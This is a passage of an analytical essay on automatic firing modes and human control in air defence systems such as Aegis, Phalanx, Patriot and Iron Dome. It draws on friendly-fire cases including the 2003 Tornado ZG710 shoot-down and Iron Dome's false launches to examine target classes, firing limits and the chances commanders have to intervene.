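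Accounts conflict about whether a soldier must order the interception that the computer recommends after its calculation, or whether the battery launches by itself while soldiers supervise.

The most useful evidence is SIPRI's finding that the choice of mode varies with the threat and the circumstances, so both versions could be right for different days or different rockets. CSIS and CEPA are less useful here because they describe the computer's work and do not discuss whether a person approves each launch. News reports that call Iron Dome automatic are no more conclusive than those about USS Gravely's Phalanx. Israeli operating orders would be better evidence than any of these sources.

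Some attacks are so large that operators are unlikely to approve every interception individually. CEPA reports that militants in Gaza launched as many as 130 rockets in a single attack in May 2021. According to CSIS, about 18 per cent of the rockets and mortar rounds fired in 2014 threatened populated areas, and its figures for 2021 imply a share of up to about 38 per cent. If the same shares applied to the 130-rocket attack, between 23 and 49 rockets would have needed an interceptor.

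If three batteries divided the rockets evenly and one person in each battery approved every launch, each person would have 8 to 16 rockets to judge. At 10 seconds per decision, that would take 80 to 160 seconds, but a rocket fired from 40 km away leaves only about 65 seconds. The operator would have to decide every four to eight seconds, approve several launches with one action, or switch to automatic. This assumes the rockets arrive together. A barrage spread over several minutes would be easier to handle.

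Requiring an operator to approve each interception would also leave some decisions to the computer. If the operator reviews only the interceptions it recommends, the rockets it classifies as harmless may go unchecked. Israel accepts this partly because each interceptor costs roughly $40,000 to $50,000, according to CSIS. But if the computer's prediction is wrong, a rocket could land on a town without anyone having decided to let it through.

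### How many chances a commander has to intervene

An automatic mode is safer when a person can act at several points, from setting the rules before an attack to destroying a missile after launch. Public sources allow this comparison:

| Point of control | Aegis | Phalanx | Patriot | Iron Dome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the firing rules | Crew writes them and captain approves | Preset tests | Designers wrote the logic, and units enter local data | Preset parameters |
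| Different modes for different targets | Yes, through doctrine statements | Boats by hand and missiles automatically, in Block 1B | Probably, for ballistic missiles by 2003 | Probably, from SIPRI's account |
| Blocking fire after the computer selects a target | Fire Inhibit Switch | Manual mode | Launchers in standby | Not public |
| Approving each shot | In three of four settings | In manual mode | In semi-automatic mode | Disputed |
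| Acting after a shot | Destroy the missile in flight | Stop the burst | Abort the missile in flight | Not public |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences. Hawley writes that the Patriot batteries in 2003 were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which suggests that crews could set that mode separately from the one for aircraft. That would explain why he calls the system "mostly" all-or-none.

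Aegis and Patriot differ most in who writes the rules. Scharre argues that Aegis doctrine expresses the captain's intentions for a particular mission, while Patriot's automation expresses the intentions of designers who wrote the rules years earlier. He slightly overstates the contrast, because the 1987 manual describes battalion staff preparing data for the computers before operations, including IFF codes. But those entries adjusted a fixed logic, whereas an Aegis crew can decide which kinds of track get an automatic response.

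Commanders can't easily add control points that the designers left out. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so the military should examine them before it signs a contract. Aegis supports this indirectly, since captains can rewrite its doctrine only because the designers made that possible. The 2003 Patriot case supports it more directly. Like the Fire Inhibit Switch, the launcher standby order stops a launch after the computer has selected a target. But the Aegis crew that Scharre watched knew that turning the key to green would let the computer fire, while the Patriot officer apparently thought that moving the launchers to "ready" was only a preparatory step.

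More settings also create more chances for error. Ten active doctrine statements make 45 pairs that could overlap, and twenty make 190. Galluch told Scharre that crews test how their statements overlap before relying on them. Montgomery, who interviewed Aegis operators, found that many of their doubts about automatic firing came from not fully understanding how the statements interact. A graded system that nobody has tested as a whole may be less predictable than one with a single switch.

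Control points also lose their value when there is no time to use them. In Montgomery's fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea, the captain has kept a person in the loop and the Fire Inhibit Switch off, as is normal in peacetime, and supersonic missiles hit the ship before the crew can respond effectively. She designed the scenario to make her case, but the speed of such missiles supports the point. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, also accepts that an operator who interferes too much during a saturation attack can defeat the purpose of the automation.

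In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, treats the ability to change modes as an important safeguard. He notes that Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. A quick return helps mainly with the next track, however. Work also recommends, where feasible and useful, building in points between automated steps for people to observe and guide the machine.

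A commander choosing a mode should therefore automate the calculations first, then test whether a person can approve shots in the time that remains. If not, the automatic response should cover only the tracks that leave too little time for approval. Aegis makes that possible, but Patriot's automatic mode, as Hawley describes it, makes it much harder. In both systems, the response depends on the label the computer gives each track. Patriot shot down the F-18 under a setting meant for ballistic missiles, so even a narrow automatic mode is unsafe if its criteria admit the wrong tracks.

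## Limiting what the system may fire at

An automatic mode acts on the computer's labels, so a commander who approves the mode needs to know the numerical criteria for each label as well as its name.

### How a target class works

A target class is a list of permitted ranges for a track's speed, altitude and course, often with a condition about IFF. The computer puts a track in the class when it meets every condition. A class for sea-skimming missiles might require an altitude below 30 metres, a speed above 250 metres per second, a course that passes within a kilometre of the ship, and no IFF reply. (These numbers are illustrative. Armed forces keep the real ones secret, because an enemy who knew them could try to stay outside them.)

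Every speed range is a compromise between missing missiles and including aircraft. A missile flying at 240 metres per second would fall outside this class. Lowering the minimum speed to 150 metres per second would include it, but also more low-flying jets.

Adding conditions can make wrong matches very rare. Suppose the system classifies a target as a certain kind of missile only if it meets four conditions. One friendly aircraft in 10 has a matching speed, one in 20 is descending steeply enough, one in 50 is heading for the battery, and one in 100 fails to answer the IFF query. If the four are unrelated, only one friendly aircraft in a million meets them all, since 10 × 20 × 50 × 100 is a million.

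Near an airfield the four conditions are related. An aircraft landing at a runway near the battery may meet three of them at once, because it has the right speed, is descending and is heading towards the battery. Only its IFF reply then keeps it out of the class, so its risk of a wrong label is one in 100, even though the average over all friendly flights may still look tiny.

### Why missiles are easier to separate than aircraft

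Once its engine stops, a rocket or ballistic missile moves under gravity and air resistance alone, so each new radar measurement should fall on the curve the computer has predicted. An aircraft under power can hold its height or turn, and soon leaves any such curve. Ballistic missiles with a range of a few hundred kilometres also fall at more than 1,000 metres per second, several times the speed of an airliner. Sea-skimming missiles are harder to tell from aircraft by speed, but few aircraft fly towards a warship 5 metres above the water.

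Aircraft are much harder to tell apart from each other, because friendly and hostile fighters fly at the same speeds and heights, and an airliner can share both with a military transport. Radar measurements can separate an aircraft from a ballistic missile, but they can't show whose aircraft it is. A crew needs IFF, flight plans, agreed routes and reports from other units to work that out, and each of these depends on equipment working or on someone passing the information along.

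Anti-radiation missiles fall between the two groups. They home in on a radar's transmissions, so they threaten the air defence battery itself. Aircraft often launch them from high altitude, and they descend towards the radar much as a returning aircraft descends towards its base. A target class wide enough to include all of these missiles is likely to include some ordinary aircraft too.

These conditions can pick out an object but not an individual person, because the computer has no information about faces, uniforms or behaviour, and a minimum speed of even 50 metres per second excludes everyone on foot. They also do not test whether anyone is inside the object, so the danger to people comes when a crewed aircraft falls into a class meant for uncrewed objects.

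### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot interceptor hit a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado bomber, ZG710, killing the pilot and the navigator. (Some accounts give the date as 22 March, which it still was in London.) ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 metres. The fullest public official account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry.

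The battery was there to protect ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot units had no role against aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They were allowed to fire only at ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, at anti-radiation missiles, so the rules excluded aircraft of any nationality.

The crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no answer, and the crew fired. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that they were following up to 50 tracks at the time and launched when the Tornado was 25 km away. The battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

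The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. ZG710 met them when it started to descend. The RAF board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

According to McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), the crew could have tightened these limits without new software by typing in narrower values by hand, but battalion headquarters never told them to. Such manual entry fits the local data entry that the 1987 Patriot manual describes.

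The rules of engagement did not catch the mistake either. They let the crew fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and the crew identified the target as one from the computer's label. The board found that the crew had complied with the rules and that the rules were not robust enough.

#### The silent IFF

ZG710's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked the IFF's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. The crew had procedures for flying home with a broken IFF, but could use them only if they knew it was broken.

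All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1. The Patriot battery could not check it, because nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but it may have mattered less. If a power failure disabled the aircraft's whole IFF system, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The codes could have made a difference only if the fault was confined to Mode 4.

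#### The missing communications equipment

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. Without their own data link, they could not see the wider picture of air traffic, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise ZG710 as friendly. The lack of a data link may also explain the missing codes. McCarthy judges that the voice relay was too slow for the crew to check a track with headquarters before firing.

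#### Who fired

The "autonomous Patriot battery operation" that the ministry lists among the causes refers to the missing link with headquarters, not to automatic firing. According to the same summary, the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide whether to engage. US Central Command, which ran the war, also found that the operators had fired in what they believed was self-defence.

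Neither account names the mode the battery was in. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, says the battery was in a semi-automatic mode and that an operator accepted the computer's wrong label and authorised the shot. Scharre cites no source for the mode and gets the date wrong by a day, but his account matches both investigations.

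The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic, which is some evidence against a human decision to fire at ZG710. A person could still have made that decision if, as seems likely, the batteries set automatic fire for ballistic missiles only. A person probably did fire, on the computer's advice.

Human approval was a weak check because the crew relied on the same label that an automatic mode would have used. The ministry says the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training did not focus on spotting false alarms.

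The ministry says the crew had one minute, but Hawley (2007) gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report on how well the system suited its operators. He does not explain the figure, and may be counting only the last stage of the decision. The ministry's figure is better supported, since the RAF board had witness statements from US personnel.

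The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. A class can include a short wait by requiring a track to meet its conditions for a set time. But a missile at twice the speed of sound, about 700 metres per second, covers 25 km in 36 seconds, so a 10-second wait would let a real one come 7 km closer.

#### Which failure mattered most

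US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF, according to Aviation Week's *British jet blamed for shoot-down by U.S. Patriot unit*. Ivor Caplin, then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the IFF failure was one factor, along with wide classification criteria and rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed (Caplin, 2004).

The British view is more useful to someone setting a target class. The RAF board accepted that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. But a commander can't count on every aircraft in a large air campaign having one, and the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. A target class is therefore unsafe if it depends on every friendly aircraft's IFF working.

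### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. It judged eight successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles did any damage. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, a sortie being one flight by one aircraft. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the field, so the board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. (If every battery had seen every flight once, the total would be about 2.5 million.)

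A system can be right about friendly aircraft 999,999 times in a million and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of its shots. Suppose there were two million observations, and one in every million led to a shot at a friendly aircraft. Those two wrongful shots and the nine correct ones would make 11 engagements, 18 per cent of them wrong.

Hawley also gives the actual record as 2 in 11, and calls the rate unacceptable. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. In the third incident, a US F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to him, but nobody was hurt. Patriot did not fire in that incident, so 2 in 11 is the better measure of wrongful Patriot shots.

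The rate of one error per million is an assumption that reproduces the two losses, not a measurement. Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. With two events observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.2 to 7, so the same system in the same war could plausibly have shot down no friendly aircraft or half a dozen.

The number of real targets matters as much as the error rate:

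| Enemy missiles engaged | Wrongful shots per million observations | Expected wrongful shots | Share of all shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 900 | 1 | 2 | 0.2% |

With nine missiles, keeping wrongful shots to 1 per cent of the total would require an error rate of about one in 22 million. With 900 missiles, the original error rate would more than meet that target. The Defense Science Board similarly observed that Patriot's mostly automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

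Combining the 11 shots also hides a difference between the two classes. Ten were at objects the system had labelled ballistic missiles, and nine of those labels were right. The other was a false track, and the shot destroyed the US Navy F/A-18 ten days after the Tornado was lost. The self-defence class accounted for only one shot by US batteries in that war, at a supposed anti-radiation missile that was actually ZG710. The class still had a purpose, because Iraq might have fired such a missile, but a class has to be narrower when its real targets are rarer.

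By the same arithmetic, an aircraft's failure to answer IFF is poor evidence that it is hostile. If one friendly flight in a hundred had a faulty transponder, the coalition would have flown 410 sorties that gave no reply. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* points out that Iraqi jets never counterattacked. Almost any aircraft that failed to answer was therefore likely to be a friendly one with a fault.

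### What changed after the Tornado

The first changes, such as the standby order that failed to save the F/A-18, restricted launches but did not change how the system labelled aircraft. According to Trench Art, commanders also barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes after the losses and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable.

The RAF worked on its aircraft's IFF. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that a control authority query every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the cockpit warning work for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the ministry said it was carrying out the recommendations. The RAF also planned to fit a newer IFF to its whole fleet of Tornado GR4s by mid-2007, according to FlightGlobal.

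The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and giving operators more control. The US Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, the system can't fire until an operator consents to that engagement. This has the same effect as putting the launchers in standby, without the drawbacks. Trainees now also practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's label.

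It is less clear whether the army narrowed the criteria themselves. The RAF board made 12 recommendations, but it did not call for this in any that the ministry published. In one, it asked British liaison officers to follow up what the Americans did. The army did write a new software version, PDB-6, to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. Hawley's team took part in its operational test in 2006 and found that wrongful shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Scharre wrote in a footnote to his 2016 report that the army had since corrected the problems. But Hawley wrote a year later that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley is the better witness because he had observed the testing himself.

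The rules for Patriot in 2003 allowed no shots at aircraft, but the system shot down two. In the Tornado's case, the computer's numerical criteria for identifying permitted targets had been too broad from the start, and nobody broke a rule or widened that class during the war.

### Iron Dome and the machine-gun fire

On the evening of 25 March 2018, rocket sirens sounded in Israeli communities near Gaza and Iron Dome fired about ten interceptors, although nobody had launched a rocket. Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, was holding a live-fire exercise, and the Israeli military said machine-gun fire had set off the system.

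Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, denied that either a person or the equipment had failed. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reported that a preliminary investigation found the military had set the system to a very high sensitivity. Haimovich said the system had detected a launch towards the village of Zikim that behaved in every way like a ballistic missile. This is physically plausible, because bullets fired upwards from a heavy machine gun follow the same kind of unpowered curve as a rocket. The conditions that distinguish rockets well from aircraft are therefore much less effective at distinguishing them from gunfire.

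Haimovich also said there were five seconds to decide, because the range was only five kilometres, according to Ynet's *Iron Dome interceptor barrage*. His figure is credible, since the estimate used earlier for rockets from Gaza gives about seven seconds at that range. Five seconds leaves no time to investigate a doubtful track.

Haimovich spoke of a moment when "we needed to decide" and said it took courage, which suggests that people took part in the decision. The Jewish Press also wrote that operators had fired. Other reports said that gunfire had triggered the system, which could describe either an automatic launch or a human response to a false alarm. Haimovich's remarks make a human decision more likely, but they would also fit a crew that chose not to stop an automatic launch.

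The ten interceptors fired in the false alarm cost $500,000 at the price Ahronheim gives, or $1 million by the estimate in The Times of Israel's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*. The alarm also sent tens of thousands of people to shelters, according to BICOM, a British organisation that reports on Israel. An Israeli tank then shelled two Hamas positions. The military's statement suggests it may have believed that the exercise was aimed at Israel, so it is unclear whether the false track, the gunfire itself or both led to the shelling. If the false track contributed, an error by a purely defensive system helped cause an attack on people in Gaza.

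The Israeli Air Force opened an inquiry under Haimovich himself, but its findings do not seem to be public. His statements suggest no change of policy. He told reporters that the system "was and is over-sensitive", in line with the military's assessment of the situation, and that he would accept high costs to reduce the risk to civilians. He also said he would intercept things in quiet periods that he would let pass in an emergency. The definition of a rocket therefore widens or narrows with the circumstances. A broad definition makes sense when few rockets are coming and interceptors are plentiful, and a narrower one when a large attack could use them up.

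The same kind of error had happened before. In November 2015 gunfire inside Gaza led Iron Dome to launch one interceptor, which exploded in mid-air with nothing to hit. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) attributed this to recent upgrades that had made the system highly sensitive. The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border* describes another false launch during a period of border protests. The military attributed that launch to "incorrect identification".

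Iron Dome's class of targets did not stay narrow either, but the military widened it knowingly and chose to keep it wide. That choice is easier to defend than Patriot's criteria because the mistaken targets were bullets rather than crewed aircraft. The argument that it is better to fire than to take a chance depends on a wrong shot hitting nobody, so it holds only while the airspace around the battery is clear. The same sensitivity beside a busy airport would need a separate justification.

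### Checking a class before relying on it

Trials can't easily prove that a class is safe. If a system makes no mistake in *n* independent observations of friendly aircraft, a tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A trial with 3,000 friendly flights and no errors shows only that the rate is below one in a thousand. At that rate, two million observations would produce 2,000 wrong labels. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million would take about three million observations without a mistake, probably more than there were in the whole 2003 campaign.

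Recorded radar tracks can provide many test cases with little effort, but only if they come from the place where the battery will operate. Records from a quiet training range would contain few aircraft descending towards a base near the battery with a dead IFF. Testing those cases deliberately is more informative. A tester can fly the local landing approaches with the IFF switched off, see how the system labels each aircraft, and repeat the check whenever the battery moves or the routes change. A commander should also ask for the results class by class, because a good overall record can hide a class that the system has never assigned to a real target.

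Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Ding notes that the tests had identified the specific risk of mistaking them for anti-radiation missiles. According to Hawley, software upgrades never fully fixed the problem, and the operators' training did not include the warning.

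## Limiting where it may fire and what it may defend

A track can match a target class and still be in the wrong place for a shot, or be heading somewhere harmless. Two of the four limits on automatic firing deal with this, and people often conflate them. The geographic limit sets the volume of air in which the system may fire, and the defensive limit allows it to fire only at things approaching what it protects.

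An airliner crossing 3 km above a base is inside the volume but is not coming at the base, so only the defensive limit protects the airliner. A cruise missile 100 km away may be heading for the base and still be outside the volume. The geographic limit protects bystanders outside the volume, and a commander can check it on a map. The defensive limit justifies automatic firing, because time runs short only when an attacker is on its way.

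### Firing arcs and range gates

A ship's gun has a firing arc, the range of directions in which it may shoot. According to Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS*, Phalanx can turn 150 degrees to either side of its centreline, which leaves a blind sector of 60 degrees. A ship with a Phalanx on each side can use one to cover the other's blind sector. Orders can also forbid firing in other directions, such as towards a ship sailing alongside.

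A range gate limits the distance at which the system may fire by making the computer ignore radar echoes from outside a set band of distances. Early versions of Phalanx opened fire at about 2,000 yards (1,830 metres), according to Naval Gazing. NavWeaps gives a longer engagement distance of 3,600 metres, which probably allows for the time the gun needs to aim.

The range gate limits which targets the gun may engage, but not how far its rounds travel. They can fly up to 5.5 km, according to Military Wiki, far beyond the gun's effective range of about 1.5 km. With a 300-degree firing arc, stray rounds could land anywhere in an area of about 79 square kilometres, while the area within effective range is about 6 square kilometres, so the area at risk is up to about 13 times larger. Rounds aimed at a sea-skimming missile hit the water much sooner, but rounds aimed higher may not.

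Phalanx applies the defensive limit by checking whether an object's predicted path would hit the ship. TWZ's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes sailors watching the gun follow a passing Boeing 737. The gun can track an airliner that will pass well clear of the ship, but the airliner's path doesn't meet the conditions for firing. For the same reason, an escort's Phalanx won't fire automatically at a missile heading for the carrier beside it.

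Aegis crews can write both limits into their doctrine.

### Patriot's defended areas and the corridors through them

Commanders on land rarely have enough Patriot batteries to protect everything, so they rank what matters most and put what they can cover on a defended asset list. U.S. Air Force doctrine requires anyone with delegated air defence authority to follow that list, the rules of engagement and the plan for the area. The area's air defence commander also sets conditions on engagements, based on the threat and how complex the engagements are.

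In the 2003 Iraq war, the defensive limit was easy to apply to ballistic missiles because their paths show where they will land. The geographic limit was harder to keep tight. According to the Defense Science Board, the coalition feared chemical warheads, so it wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude and cover large areas. Defending a larger and higher volume of airspace gives more protection against chemicals, but that volume also contains more friendly aircraft.

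A safe corridor removes part of that volume. It is a lane with fixed edges and heights, along which friendly aircraft fly home while the batteries hold their fire. If 95 per cent of the 410 flights without an IFF reply in the earlier example had kept to a corridor, about 20 would have appeared outside one. The real number would probably be higher, since battle damage can disable an aircraft's navigation and its IFF together.

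Corridors have other weaknesses. An enemy who learns the routes can fly along them. The battery also has to know the routes, and the Defense Science Board warned that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". An order to hold fire at aircraft in a corridor does not protect an aircraft that the computer has labelled a missile. A corridor would have protected Tornado ZG710 only if the order had covered every track inside it, whatever its label.

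### Iron Dome and the landing point

By CSIS's figures, an Iron Dome battery can defend a circle less than 7 km in radius, about a tenth of its range. Even inside that circle, it does not fire at rockets that its computer predicts will land on open ground.

This is a very clear defensive limit, but people still have to set its width by marking which ground counts as populated and adding a margin for prediction error. For a town 2 km square, a margin of 500 metres on every side increases the protected area from 4 square kilometres to almost 9. Rockets that would have landed harmlessly in the added area now each use up an interceptor. Cutting the margin saves interceptors but increases the risk that a rocket lands on the edge of town.

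The rule depends on an accurate track. It did not prevent the false launches of March 2018, because the computer mistook gunfire for a rocket heading for the village of Zikim. The rule also doesn't account for other aircraft. The interceptor meets the rocket somewhere along its path, so Israel needs a separate geographic limit to keep its own aircraft and airliners out of the way.

### Why the open sea is easier

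At sea, rounds that miss fall into the water. The captain usually knows which vessels are within 5 km, can steer away from them, and sees few aircraft flying low towards the ship. A base on land cannot move, people live around it, and its own aircraft take off and land inside the volume that its guns defend.

The US Army faced this problem when it brought Phalanx ashore in Iraq. Insurgents were firing mortars and rockets at its bases, often in small teams that left before anyone could respond. Corbett, Beigh and Thompson (2012), in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar (C-RAM) Joint Intercept Capability*, describe how the US military mounted the naval gun on flatbed trailers and connected it through a command system to radars the artillery already used to find enemy mortars. Operators can run the system remotely from the base's defence centre. Corbett, Beigh and Thompson do not say whether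 an operator approves each burst.

At sea, Phalanx fires solid darts of very dense metal, originally depleted uranium. For use on land, the Army switched to explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they hit nothing. The manufacturer, Raytheon, wrote in one part of a briefing that self-destruction eliminates falling shot, but in the conclusions it claimed only that self-destruction reduces the damage. The weaker claim is more plausible, because fragments of the shell still fall.

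Ammunition that destroys itself does not protect an aircraft flying through the burst, so the gun also has to share information with air traffic control. At Balad, north of Baghdad, radar controllers sometimes handled more than 550 aircraft operations in a day, or about one every two and a half minutes (Edwards, 2008). Their airspace covered central Iraq, so only some of those aircraft came near the gun. The traffic they handled included civilian flights, according to *Controllers keep air traffic on course* (Franks, 2005).

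Several arrangements connected the gun to this traffic. The Sentinel radars that help detect incoming rounds also help manage the airspace. The command system merges tracks from many sensors into one picture and sends it to the weapons, according to the manufacturer's description in SLDinfo's *The Next Phase of Missile Defense*. At Balad, the same Air Force wing ran both the defence centre and the radar controllers. If different organisations ran them, a base would need a formal agreement on who can order the gun to hold fire, and how quickly.

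The gun's engagement zone is small, and incoming rounds often pass outside it. One task force recorded more than 589 successful warnings but only 24 interceptions. Corbett and colleagues think the warnings save more lives than the gun does, since they give people up to 15 seconds to lie down or reach a bunker. A commander can therefore tightly restrict the airspace the gun may fire into with only a modest loss of protection, as long as the warning system covers the whole base.

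The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine publication *JWP 3-63*, which the ministry withdrew in 2019, required that air defence should not threaten civilian or neutral air traffic.

The land gun's target list has grown since SIPRI described it as limited to incoming projectiles. US forces in Baghdad have used the gun to shoot down drones attacking the American embassy, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Army C-RAM Air Defenses Neutralize Iranian-Backed Drone Attack on US Embassy*. A mortar round follows a curve that no aircraft flies, but a drone can fly level and turn like a light aircraft. The wider list makes the traffic picture more important, because the shape of a track now distinguishes targets from friendly aircraft less reliably.

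### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

On 25 February 1991, US and British warships were shelling Iraqi positions on the coast of Kuwait. Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at them that day, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot one down. The same day, USS Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff from the battleship USS Missouri, which was two to three miles away, and some of the rounds flew past the chaff and hit the Missouri.

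The main official record is GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a US Defense Department account of friendly fire that might have involved uranium ammunition. It confirms that the gun was in its automatic engagement mode. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most had lost their energy and bounced off, but one pierced thin metal and passed through a guest cabin. *TAB H* reports no casualties, but Naval Gazing reports one slight injury.

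TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst later in the day. In that version, the Gloucester had already left, and another British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. The Missouri responded to the false alarm by firing chaff, which fell between the two ships. The Defense Department's record treats the day's events as one engagement. TWZ's version is more detailed and better explains the chaff's position. If it is right, the Phalanx fired when there was no missile.

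The machine selected the target in a mode the crew had chosen. The burst is officially recorded as a malfunction, with no cause given. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a test for a missile's speed should have excluded it. A commander would need to know whether the equipment was faulty or the tests let through something their designers had not intended, because a fault calls for a repair, while a loose test would produce the same shot the next time a friendly force used chaff.

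The Missouri was behind the target, well beyond the range at which Phalanx can expect to hit a missile, but within reach of its bullets. A geographic limit could have prevented the hits. Seen side-on from 4 km, a battleship 270 metres long fills about 4 degrees of the horizon, so blocking 10 degrees would have protected it and left the gun free to fire across 290 of its 300 degrees. However, the blocked sector has to move as the ships move, and the gun cannot engage a missile coming from that direction.

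### The Yugiri and the A-6

The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down the A-6 towing its practice target on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. The aircraft approached from the left in clear weather, at 700 feet and 340 knots (about 175 metres per second).

Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical failure and said the gun's programming should have kept it from shooting down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese Defense Agency's investigation later blamed the gunnery officer for ordering the crew to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and the captain for missing the mistake. The radar had locked on to the aircraft, but a person gave the order to fire. The officials had apparently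 trusted a limit in the machine, but the protection depended on a procedure that the officers did not follow.

Accounts disagree about how far behind the aircraft the target was. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that US officials put it at about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was 100 metres long. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), a user-written entry, gives 5.5 to 6 km. The longer distances are far more plausible, since 100 metres would have put the aircraft beside the aiming point of a gun that fired 50 rounds a second.

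With the target 2.5 miles (4 km) behind the aircraft, a simple geographic limit would have worked. The aircraft would have reached the ship 23 seconds before the target. By the time the target came within the gun's opening range of 1,830 metres, the aircraft would have been more than 2 km past the ship, so the crew only had to hold fire until then. With a 100-metre cable, the target would have followed about half a second behind the aircraft, and no timing could have separated them.

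The defensive limit did not protect the A-6, because the exercise sent it straight at the ship. Any test of speed and direction would class a friendly aircraft on that course as an attacker. The same problem arises whenever aircraft return to a carrier past its escorts. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one F/A-18 from the carrier it was protecting and narrowly missed a second. According to Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, the Navy's investigation found a series of mistakes that night and a longer pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. A carrier group's own aircraft fly around it, so it loses much of the advantage of open sea.

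### Whether the defensive limit is in the machine or in the orders

| System | What sets the volume | What makes it defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, firing automatically | Firing arc, range gate and short reach | The computer's test of whether the object would hit the ship |
| Phalanx, firing by hand | The same gun and reach | Orders and the operator's judgement |
| Aegis | Doctrine, within the missiles' range | Doctrine |
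| Patriot, against aircraft | The battery's position and range, and any corridors | Orders about what to protect |
| Iron Dome | The battery's position and range | The predicted landing point and a map of protected places |

Phalanx comes closest to having its limit built into the hardware, because its gun reaches only about 1.5 km. Iron Dome's limit is set in software and in the map that its commanders supply. An Aegis captain can change the limit. Nothing physical stops a Patriot crew from firing at an aircraft that is flying away, and the war in Ukraine has shown how much use a crew can make of that freedom.

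### Patriots as ambush weapons in Ukraine

On 14 January 2024 a Russian A-50, a large aircraft that carries a radar to watch the airspace, disappeared over the Sea of Azov. Its 15 crew reportedly died. Kyiv Post (2024) reported that the Russian side claimed its own forces had shot it down by mistake. TWZ's *U.S. Army Officer Confirms Russian A-50 Radar Jet Was Shot Down* (2024) reports that Colonel Rosanna Clemente of the US Army's 10th Army Air and Missile Defense Command later told a US military symposium that a Patriot had shot down the aircraft. She called it a "SAMbush", an ambush with surface-to-air missiles.

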